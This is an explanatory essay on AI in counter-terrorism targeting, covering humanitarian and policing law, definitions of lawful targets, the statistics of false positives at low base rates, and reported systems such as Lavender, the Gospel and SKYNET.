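# Counter-terrorism AI that must spare innocent people

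## What counter-terrorism AI does and which rules bind it

Counter-terrorism is the work governments do to find and stop people who plan, support or carry out terrorist attacks. Police, intelligence agencies and armed forces now use artificial intelligence for parts of this work. Software sorts intercepted messages, compares faces in video, ranks people by how suspicious their records look and, in some armed forces, proposes targets for attack. A flagged name may lead to anything from a second look by an analyst to an arrest or an air strike.

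Such a system can harm innocent people in two ways. It can misidentify someone as a terrorist, or lead its users to do so. It can also correctly identify a terrorist and prompt an action that harms bystanders, meaning innocent people who are near the target or who depend on something the action destroys, such as a clinic's power supply.

An invented case shows why the two harms need separate treatment. An agency is hunting a bomb-maker in a crowded city, and its software flags the phone of a taxi driver who has stopped at the bomb-maker's workshop four times in a month. A strike on the taxi on an empty road would kill an innocent man, even though it would hurt no bystanders. Further checks clear the driver and identify the real bomb-maker. Analysts are surest of his identity late at night, when his phone, voice and face at the door all match, but his children and the family downstairs are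 also in the building then. A strike at that hour would endanger them even though the agency had identified the right man. Waiting until he drives out alone would protect them, but analysts would then see only a car from above and have to guess who was driving.

### The jobs that AI does

Most of the detailed public writing is about armed forces. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense published military doctrine into a cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. They consider AI support for setting goals more an aspiration than a reality, and place current and near-future uses in the other three phases. In those phases, software may describe (filter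 and flag information), forecast (predict movements) or recommend (propose a target or a course of action).

Counter-terrorism AI starts by searching. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive explainer by Airwars, a group that campaigns on civilian harm, follows a fictional strike in a war between two states. Airwars says the technology in the story is already in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and flag twelve sites. The military then draws a virtual fence around one, a disused community centre, and tracks every phone that enters. Software intercepts and translates a text message from one phone, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency procedure. The analyst cannot read the regional dialect, and the duty translator is away.

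Next the system combines the phone owner's call records, social media connections and face-recognition footage into a 1-to-10 score for how likely he is to belong to the opposing army. It classifies every resident who scores seven or above as a member. The man in the story scores seven. About a fifth of his Instagram followers are members of that army, he has phoned members six times in two weeks, and cameras have recorded him near one of its bases. This evidence could equally describe a soldier's cousin. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the score. The story shows where errors can enter and how a doubtful translation at one step becomes a reason for haste at the next, but because it is fiction, it is not evidence of how often such errors happen.

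A score becomes a nomination when the software puts a person on a list of proposed targets. Blanchard and Bruun describe one method that looks for people whose daily habits correlate with those of existing suspects. Other tools track people already on the list. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a chosen target reaches a given place. If that place is the family home, a strike there also endangers his family.

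Before an attack, software can also help with the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian objects, for instance by mapping the infrastructure a neighbourhood relies on. Planning tools compare courses of action and available resources. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot for planning strikes, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war. After an attack, AI may help assess the damage. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff, abandoned a database of records and built an AI assistant to speed up the work.

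Online platforms use classifiers to find terrorist propaganda and compare new uploads with digital fingerprints of known material. They may mistakenly remove the posts or accounts of innocent users, who may include journalists or human rights groups documenting an attack. Each error is much less serious than a wrongful arrest, but platforms make far more of these decisions.

An AI system may end up being used for something other than its original purpose. Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, began as a tool for analysing video, but operators later used it for targeting, according to *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025). Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and argue that it calls for a new legal review, because reviewers approved the system for a different use.

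### Support systems and autonomous weapons

A targeting support system, usually called an AI decision-support system in the literature, is software that finds, ranks or checks possible targets for a human who decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications include landmines.

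An autonomous weapon that misclassifies a civilian as a fighter will attack the civilian unless something stops it, whereas a support system that makes the same error causes harm only if a person accepts its output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore focus on limits fixed in advance (types of target, area, duration) and on a means of stopping the weapon. Safeguards for support systems depend on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

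The human check is then the only protection, and it can be weak. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and allowing only three minutes per target makes it more likely. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023. They argue that the software is now so involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets that it can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. If they are right, calling a system "decision support" does not show that a human exercised any judgement.

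Some equipment fits both categories. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. The Department of Defense directive that governs American practice, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also has a middle category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, asks how specific a group must be. If a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, the tanks may have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still carrying out the commander's choice. The same difficulty would arise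 with a group of suspects who leave a meeting in different cars.

The directive also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and still disagree on what the term "autonomous weapons" covers. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the update treat targeting software itself as a weapon system, whichever drone or missile delivers the force. This seems a good way to help protect innocent people, since misidentification usually begins in the software, well before anyone fires.

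### The law of war

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, governs the use of counter-terrorism AI in an armed conflict. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out this law most fully. Three of the treaty's principles matter most for such AI.

The principle of distinction in Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants at all times and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and a civilian population keeps its civilian character even when some fighters live among it. A system that follows these rules has to classify every resident as a civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. Missing data, a switched-off phone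 or an empty social media profile cannot by themselves count against a person.

The proportionality rule, also in Article 51, prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so an attack's legality depends on what the attacker could reasonably have expected beforehand. The treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, which is why people dispute whether software could calculate if an attack is proportionate. An enemy who hides among civilians breaks the law, but under the express terms of Article 51 the attacker still has its own duties towards those civilians.

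Article 57 sets out the principle of precautions, which turns the other two principles into steps. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not go ahead if that harm would be excessive. Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

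These rules protect misidentified people and bystanders unequally. Proportionality, the choice of means and warnings protect bystanders but do almost nothing for a misidentified person, because the attacker believes he is the target and counts his death as a military advantage. The rules that protect him are the duty to verify targets, the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt and the duty to cancel an attack. An army can therefore estimate collateral damage carefully for every strike and still kill a great many innocent people if its target list is inaccurate.

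Assaad and Dorsey stress that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets and weighing harm whatever technology they use, and that the obligation to comply "cannot be outsourced to technology".

### States outside the Protocol

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified Additional Protocol I, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Among the states that fight armed groups, the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign it. The treaty was also written mainly for wars between states, whereas in most armed counter-terrorism a state fights a group.

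Customary law fills much of the gap. Its rules bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law, whether or not they have signed a treaty. In the Red Cross study of customary humanitarian law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude that state practice has made proportionality a customary rule in both international and non-international conflicts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2020) considers the duty to take precautions customary in both kinds of conflict too, and holds that these rules bind armed groups as well as states. It adds that the ban on disproportionate attacks is absolute and does not depend on what an attacker finds feasible.

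The presumption of civilian status is less firmly established. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary published at West Point, notes that the Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained such a presumption. The institute's other *2023 DoD Manual Revision* commentary quotes one of the reasons, which was that a presumption might tempt defenders to stop separating fighters from civilians and so put more civilians at risk. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised the manual, which now recognises a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The department added that commanders may still act quickly on a good-faith reading of what they know.

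The two wordings are similar, but the Protocol's test is whether there is doubt, while the American test is what the information "indicates". A score of seven out of ten arguably indicates something but still leaves plenty of doubt. The treaty's parties also disagree on how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified it, it declared that it applies the rule only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information.

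### The law of policing

Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs the use of force. Under the United Nations' 1990 principles on the use of force and firearms, officers may fire at a person only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few closely related situations, and only when milder means would not be enough. They may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. A police officer who finds a known terrorist asleep has to arrest him, whereas a soldier in war may attack a sleeping enemy fighter.

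Proportionality also means different things in war and in policing. In war, it requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, without counting the target's own life. In policing, the suspect's life counts too, whatever group they belong to.

The European Court of Human Rights applied this standard to a counter-terrorist operation in *McCann and Others v United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army, believing they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three carried no detonator, and the car held no bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them, but found by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. A system that identified the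 three as IRA members would have been correct, but under policing law the use of lethal force depended on what they were about to do, and the authorities were wrong about that.

### Why the two regimes collide

The facts of a conflict determine which body of law applies, whatever a government calls its campaign. Violence between a state and a group counts as armed conflict when it is intense enough and the group is organised enough, and terrorism often falls near both thresholds. A network may fight openly in one country, keep a cell in a second and have a single financier in a third. Lawyers disagree on whether the armed conflict extends to its members in the second and third countries. Armed forces also now do more than fight, as the ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts in 2015* (2015) observed, and the same unit may be in combat one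 day and keeping order the next.

Governments have a reason to prefer one legal regime over the other, because the choice affects what force they may use. In September 2025 American forces began killing suspected drug traffickers in boats at sea. The administration told Congress that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict with cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations. Many lawyers outside the government replied that no armed conflict existed, so policing law applied and the killings were unlawful. Better software for identifying the boats would not settle that dispute. Whoever specifies a system has to know which regime will govern its outputs, because the same flag on the same person may permit an attack under the law of armed conflict but only surveillance or arrest under policing law.

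### The vocabulary of error

Whichever law applies, someone must judge how far to trust a flag, and that requires a few statistical terms. Suppose an agency tests its software on 100 people, 10 of whom are terrorists. That share is far higher than in any real city, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Terrorists (10)** | 8 | 2 |
| **Innocent people (90)** | 9 | 81 |

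The base rate is the share of terrorists in the population being searched, here 10 of 100 people, or 10%. Recall is the share of terrorists the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are terrorists, here 8 of 17, or about 47%.

People easily confuse the last two. In this table, more than half of the flagged people are innocent, although the false positive rate is 10%. That rate is the nine mistakes divided by the number of innocent people, while the share of flags that are wrong is the same nine divided by the number of people flagged. When terrorists are rarer, precision falls even if the software works just as well.

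The threshold is the score above which the system flags someone. With a higher threshold, the software might flag 6 terrorists and 2 innocent people. Precision would rise to 75% and the false positive rate would drop to about 2%, but recall would fall to 60% because the agency would miss four terrorists instead of two. Seven fewer innocent people would be flagged, but the two additional terrorists missed might go on to attack someone. In practice, the threshold also determines when the doubt in Article 50 has ended, and a developer may set it long before any commander sees a name.

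The "precision" in "precision strike" means weapon accuracy, or how close a weapon lands to its aim point, which is different from precision in the sense used here. Claims that AI makes war more precise can confuse the two. Assaad and Dorsey contrast such claims with the reports of civilian harm from Gaza. A more accurate weapon may well spare the family downstairs from the bomb-maker, but it is also more likely to hit the taxi driver if his name is still on the list.

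## Defining who counts as a target

A classifier is software that sorts people or things into categories, usually by learning from examples. To build one that finds terrorists, engineers start with records of people whom analysts have labelled as terrorists and, ideally, of people labelled as innocent. The software finds which features of those records, such as calls, journeys and contacts, go with each label, and then scores everyone else by how closely they match. The labels are its only source for what "terrorist" means. If analysts have labelled an armed group's ambulance drivers as terrorists, the software will look for ambulance drivers, and a test against the same labels will count every one it finds as a success.

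An agency can label people by membership (they belong to the group), function (they do a certain job for it), conduct (they have carried out or are preparing a particular act) or association (they know, live with or resemble its members). In the city where the agency is hunting the bomb-maker, a membership label would cover the group's accountant. A function label could cover the bomb-maker but not the accountant. A conduct label would cover a teenager who once carried a box of detonators for money, and an association label would cover the taxi driver.

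### What the law of war allows

No treaty defines the "direct part in hostilities" that costs civilians their protection from attack. The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) is a detailed attempt to do so. It followed five years of meetings with military, government and academic lawyers, but it gives only the ICRC's own view and binds nobody. Under this guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it meets all three of these conditions:

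- The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- The act, or a coordinated operation of which it is an integral part, would cause that harm directly.
- Its purpose is to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

Planting a bomb on an army patrol's route meets all three tests. Giving the group money does not, because many other people must act before any harm follows. A man who shoots a soldier in a quarrel over a debt fails the last one.

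A civilian who plants a bomb loses protection from attack while preparing the bombing, carrying it out, and travelling to and from the site, then regains that protection. Lawyers call this the "revolving door". The ICRC defends it, arguing that even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. If that is right, a high score for past conduct cannot by itself justify attacking a civilian today.

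The ICRC treats people as members of an organised armed group if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding acts of direct participation in hostilities. Members are lawful targets until they give up that role, even between operations or while asleep. The ICRC rejects abstract affiliation and family ties as tests of membership because they invite error and abuse. Recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also take part in the fighting, and so do people who make or smuggle weapons outside specific military operations. On this reading, building a bomb for a specific attack would make the bomb-maker a lawful target, but building up a general stock might not.

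The United States uses a wider test. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts the ICRC's reading with the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which also reaches people in support roles. Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group*, a commentary on the manual, explains the case for this. An army's own logistics and intelligence staff are lawful targets, so a rule that protects people who do the same work for an armed group favours the group. The two tests can give different answers about the same person:

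| Person | ICRC guidance | Pentagon manual |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time fighter, asleep at home | Lawful target | Lawful target |
| Maker of bombs for general stock | Civilian | Probably a member |
| Cook who travels with the fighters | Civilian | May count as a member |
| Farmer who planted one bomb and went home | Civilian again | Depends on whether he has stopped for good |
| Fighter who quietly left a year ago | Civilian, if he has settled into civilian life | Lawful target unless his departure is clear |

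Just Security accepts the manual's general approach but finds its signs of membership too broad. These signs include entering safehouses closed to outsiders, using the group's clandestine routes and travelling with its members in remote places. The manual supports several of them with American court cases about detention at Guantanamo Bay, but the legal grounds for detaining someone are broader than those for killing them, and American courts tend to defer to the government on national security. Many armed groups also govern territory, where residents may have little choice but to use the group's roads and buildings.

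A careful commander can treat such signs as clues and ask what else might explain them. Software computes each sign as a feature for everyone, and the resulting score may not separate members from people who merely live under the group's rule. This is a good reason to train on the ICRC's narrower test even where national law permits a broader one. The drawback is that the narrower test excludes suppliers and recruiters as targets, though they may do more for the group than any single fighter. The state has to arrest them, cut off their money or disrupt their work in some other way.

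Criminal suspects need a separate label from military targets, because criminal law covers people whom the law of war protects. American prosecutors have charged people with terrorism offences for intending to give medical aid to al-Qaeda. Such people may be proper suspects for a court without being targets for an air strike. An agency loses this distinction if it merges police and military lists under the single word "terrorist".

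### Measuring a contested concept

In *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis*, the philosopher of science Yee (2024) argues that the problem is more fundamental than any particular legal test. A construct is something that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer, such as intelligence. Yee holds that terrorism is a construct that depends partly on values, so two people may agree on every fact about a bombing and still disagree about whether it was terrorism. A system meant to measure such a construct can fail in three ways.

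Terrorism may lack construct legitimacy, meaning that the concept is too unclear or unstable to measure. Yee cites a review of more than 100 definitions of terrorism, which found that they shared, at most, the production of violence. Some definitions don't require violence at all. A 2014 Saudi law, for example, classed calls for atheist thought as terrorism.

A system may also lack criterion validity, meaning its results do not agree with those of other accepted measures. Yee compares two models that used similar satellite data, one with a reported accuracy of 95% and the other with a false positive rate as high as 21%. This comparison is weak because the first model predicted the type of weapon used in an attack and the second predicted where attacks would happen. A better argument comes from the Global Terrorism Database, which many researchers use to train models. Unknown perpetrators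 committed nearly half of the attacks it records for 2002 to 2019, so nobody can tell whether the known perpetrators are typical.

Finally, a system may lack construct validity, meaning that it does not reliably track the intended concept. This can happen gradually as the concept changes, which Yee calls validity drift. In late eighteenth-century France, for example, "terrorism" meant violence by the state, so a model trained on cases from that period would miss most of what people now call terrorism.

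Yee concludes that machine learning should at most identify particular individuals already known as terrorists. Governments should not use it to find unknown members of a general class of terrorists or to forecast attacks.

A narrower definition would answer much of the objection about legitimacy. For example, the label could be "has a lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding attacks for the military wing of this named group". Analysts would then need no general theory of terrorism, and two agencies could check each other's labels against the same wording. Yee accepts that such constructs can be legitimate in specific contexts. Recording the date of every label and retesting the system regularly would also limit drift.

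However, a better-worded definition cannot reveal a person's role or supply missing facts about unknown attackers. Phone records show who called whom, but the same pattern of calls may come from a commander's deputy or his brother-in-law. Some value judgement also remains, since someone has to decide whether a supplier of bomb parts "prepares" attacks.

The exception for known individuals is sensible but narrower than it seems. Yee's example is Osama bin Laden, whom software could look for without a general concept of a terrorist. Most names on a target list are far less clear-cut, and whoever added them applied a definition of a terrorist. Tracking known people is also error-prone. Yee cites an estimate that Nexus 7, an American tool for following known terrorists and groups in Iraq and Afghanistan, was at best 70% accurate.

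Yee also argues that if experts cannot agree on who is a terrorist, there is little hope of automating the decision. Human analysts face the same disagreement without software, but automation can apply one analyst's loose label to a whole population.

### Where labels go wrong

Nobody can observe membership or function in bulk, so developers use proxies, which are measurable traits that tend to go with the label. In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, published a book under a pen name about building a "target machine". According to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), the book's examples of incriminating features included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. A militant avoiding surveillance may do all of these, but so may a family that bombing has driven from one shelter to the next. A proxy that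 works in peacetime can therefore fail in a war, when many innocent people begin to do the same things as suspects.

Tracking a phone is an unreliable way to track a person. Yee quotes a source for leaked documents on American drone strikes who recalled learning, months or years later, that a phone thought to be a suspect's had been "his mother's phone the whole time". Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

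Confirmed cases are also scarce. Yee describes SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that searched phone data in Pakistan for likely couriers. The agency tracked more than 55 million phones, but the algorithm learned from only a small number of known terrorists. These cases are unlikely to be typical, since agencies can more easily confirm people who use phones, hold senior posts or get caught. A system trained on them will find similar terrorists, and innocent people who resemble them, more easily than a courier who never makes a call.

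A classifier also needs examples of people who are not targets. The most useful examples are people who resemble targets, such as a fighter's cousin, his landlord or the policeman on his street, because they help the software learn to tell the two apart. Analysts produce these examples whenever they investigate someone and clear them. After the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reported that Israel's Gospel system lacked data on what was not a target because analysts had discarded the intelligence they examined and rejected. Keeping the rejected files would be an easy remedy, but the agency would then hold records on people it had cleared.

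Labels can change with policy even when nobody's behaviour has changed. Yee cites research finding that, before 2012, the Obama administration routinely left men and boys of military age out of its counts of collateral damage, which in effect treated them as combatants. If engineers trained a system on such records, each misidentified man killed in a strike would become another example of a terrorist. The system would then flag more people like him, and testing it against the same records would not reveal the mistake.

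More recently, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed a directive that, according to The Hill, widens the range of people American forces may target beyond the senior leaders on whom earlier policy focused. A model that ranks likely leaders would need new labels and a new test before anyone could rely on it to find junior members.

### Strikes on patterns of behaviour

In a signature strike, the attacker targets unidentified people because their behaviour suggests they are fighters. The United States carried out such strikes in its drone campaigns, and Yee, citing leaked documents, reports that many drone strikes were of this kind.

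Attacking an unidentified person is not always unlawful. Soldiers in battle rarely know their opponents' names, and under the ICRC guidance, behaviour can show that someone has a combat function, for example if they have repeatedly taken part in the fighting. The lawfulness of such an attack depends on whether the behaviour is itself hostile. Firing a mortar at a base is direct participation, whoever does it. Four men who load heavy sacks into a van outside the bomb-maker's workshop at night may be preparing an attack, but they may also be builders avoiding daytime traffic. Software that has learned the pattern from past strikes cannot distinguish the two unless its training data include innocent cases like this one.

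Mistakes are also harder to discover when the targets are unnamed. Relatives, journalists or later intelligence may show that a named target was the wrong man, but an agency that attacks four unnamed men in a van may never learn who they were, and may go on counting the pattern as a success. A cautious rule would permit an attack based on behaviour alone only when the behaviour observed at that moment is direct participation in hostilities. Any other pattern could justify surveillance until analysts identify the people. Under this rule, some real fighters would get away because they met unarmed and dispersed before anyone identified them.

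### The Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed public accounts of these problems come from Israel's war in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks structures from which the army believes militants operate and passes its recommendations to an analyst. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, has said on the record that it produced 100 targets a day in May 2021, compared with about 50 per year previously. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, for an investigation published in November 2023, that the system ran "a mass assassination factory". Its recommendations reportedly include the private homes of suspected militants, so a home is wrongly marked if the suspicion about its resident is wrong.

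Lavender is software that marks people as targets. The account of how officers used it rests on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared the testimony with the Guardian before publishing in April 2024. According to the officers, "human target" in earlier wars meant a senior commander whom the army could kill at home even with civilians present. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, they said, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to software to find them.

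Lavender reportedly gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Its list of suspects peaked at 37,000 people, but the number depended on where the threshold was set. One officer said that on days without enough targets, they attacked at a lower threshold because superiors "really shouted at us" for more. He said that when the definition of a militant was broader, the machine began to flag civil defence workers and police officers.

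About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system 90% accurate. The check measured the system's precision but did not measure its recall. It also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than having a combat function. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used the term as loosely, they would have counted some civilians as correct, and the share of lawful targets would have been below 90%.

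Officers said the system repeatedly flagged people by mistake, including militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a militant's old phone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man, since the military wings have no women. This check could not catch the mistake when a militant's phone had passed to his brother or son.

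Once "Where's Daddy?" showed that a listed man was at home, the air force often bombed the house at night. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The army preferred unguided bombs for junior targets, to save expensive ones. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

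Some officers defended the system. One trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Another said that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time and that he accepted the margin of error. The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, yet the approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came around the end of that period. Another said that the permissive limits lasted for most of his service.

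The Israeli military rejects the central claims. In a statement quoted by the Washington Times (2024), it denied using AI to identify terrorists or to estimate whether a given person is one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reproduces the military's reply to the Guardian, in which it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of operatives eligible for attack. The military also told +972 Magazine that an analyst independently examines each target, and that it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each attack individually. UPI (2024) reported that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended Lavender as a means of collecting and analysing information.

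An Israeli officer's own account counts against the denial about what the software does. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, introduced by the organisers as "Colonel Yoav", described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that humans made the final decisions. He was describing the 2021 fighting and did not name Lavender, but a tool of this kind does estimate whether a person is a militant.

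How officers used such tools after October 2023 is harder to establish. The military's written rules may well require an independent examination that officers under pressure did not carry out. Six people with first-hand experience gave significant evidence, but a single team of journalists selected and interviewed them, and outsiders cannot inspect the sample or the target files. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection, but that the evidence suggests the military put speed ahead of accuracy.

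Later reporting has added information without settling this dispute. A more recent Lieber Institute commentary criticises Israel's use of AI to compile target lists alongside large-scale facial recognition in Gaza. In 2026 the newspaper Haaretz described internal military documents about Server in the Sky, software aboard Israeli drones that detects and classifies targets during flight. These documents are stronger evidence of the software's existence and purpose than anonymous recollections would be. The target definition for such a system has to be right before take-off, because the software applies it in the air.

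### Writing a usable definition

A target definition should be specific enough for two analysts to read the same file and usually reach the same answer. For strikes in the hunt for the bomb-maker, it might look like this (the numbers are only illustrations):

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Conflict and group | The military wing of one named group, in one armed conflict |
| Qualifying role | Lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding attacks |
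| Required evidence | Two independent sources that show the role itself |
| Insufficient evidence | Family ties, contacts, visits to a building or possession of a phone, even in combination |
| Excluded people | Medical and religious staff, civil defence workers, police without a combat role, political and welfare staff, former members |
| Expiry | 30 days after the last evidence of the role; 7 days for a link between a person and a phone |
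| Changes | New legal approval, new labels and a new test |

The exclusions must apply to the training data as well as the written rules. If civil defence workers appear among the positive examples, a written rule excluding them will not stop the software from flagging similar people. They belong among the negative examples, labelled as civilians. A policeman who joins an attack loses his exclusion for as long as the attack lasts, because he is taking a direct part in hostilities. The row on insufficient evidence will cause the agency to miss some real targets, because careful members of a group may leave little evidence beyond contacts and visits.

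Listings need an expiry date because people leave armed groups, often without telling anyone. The ICRC accepts lasting distance from the group and a return to civilian life as evidence of leaving. The Pentagon manual expects former members to show clearly that they have left, for example by joining a reconciliation programme. Just Security points out that this may be impossible in practice for someone who still lives under the group's control, and warns that the rule could let forces strike on outdated intelligence. If listings expire automatically, the agency has to show that a person is still a member, so former fighters don't have to prove that they have left.

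Terrorists can exploit such a rule by staying quiet until their listing expires. The agency can reduce this risk by ending only the permission to attack and continuing surveillance, but then some people who really have left the group will be watched for longer.

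## Deciding how certain the system must be

A good definition tells analysts what to look for, but they can rarely be sure that a particular person meets it. Whoever sets the system's threshold decides how much doubt to accept, and therefore how many innocent people the system will flag. Because terrorists are rare, that number can be far larger than you would expect from the system's test results.

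### When targets are rare

Suppose the agency hunting the bomb-maker searches a whole city of 2,000,000 people, of whom 2,000 meet the target definition, a base rate of 0.1%. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the software flags 1,800 of the targets and 19,980 of the 1,998,000 innocent people. Its precision is 1,800 divided by 21,780, or about 8%, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags are innocent. Precision is this low because the city has 999 innocent people for every target, so even 1% of the innocent people far outnumber all the targets.

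| Recall | False positive rate | Targets flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 19,980 | 8% | 200 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1,800 | 200 | 90% | 200 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 1,200 | 200 | 86% | 800 |

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% raises precision to about 90% if recall stays the same, but the agency would need better software or better data to do that. If it only raises the threshold on its current software, recall falls to 60% in this example, and the agency misses 800 targets instead of 200. Compared with the first row, it flags 19,780 fewer innocent people and misses 600 more targets, so it spares about 33 innocent people for each additional target missed. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the agency does to the people it flags, since a second look by an analyst harms them much less than an arrest or a strike.

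The agency could also search fewer people. Suppose it runs the software only on 20,000 people known to have had contact with the group, and 1,000 of the targets are among them. At the original error rates, it would flag 900 targets and 190 innocent people, a precision of 83%. But it would never examine the other 1,000 targets. The false positive rate would probably rise as well, because people in contact with a group tend to resemble its members. At a false positive rate of 10%, the agency would flag 1,900 innocent people and precision would drop to 32%.

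A list can have high overall precision and still include weak cases. A list with a precision of 90%, the figure Israeli officers reportedly accepted for Lavender, might contain 1,000 people who are each 99% likely to be targets and 1,000 who are each 81% likely. A commander deciding whether to attack one person needs the probability for that person, so a threshold should apply to each name separately.

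### The dispute over SKYNET

SKYNET, an American programme that searched Pakistani phone data for couriers, provides real figures for these calculations. In May 2015 The Intercept published slides about it that Edward Snowden had leaked from the National Security Agency. According to the slides, at a setting where the software missed half of the known couriers, one version had a false positive rate of 0.18% and a better one had a rate of 0.008%.

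Applied to the 55 million phones in the data, the two rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false flags. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers (an illustrative number), the better version would have found 500 of them, and about 10% of its flags would have been right. One of the highest scores went to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who covers militants may travel and make calls much as a courier does.

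In February 2016 Ars Technica reported in a headline that the programme "may be killing thousands of innocent people". Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights data, told the magazine that the agency had too few known terrorists to train and test such a model properly. The slides mention seven known couriers. With so few, a claim to have found half of them depends on three or four people, so the true recall could be very different.

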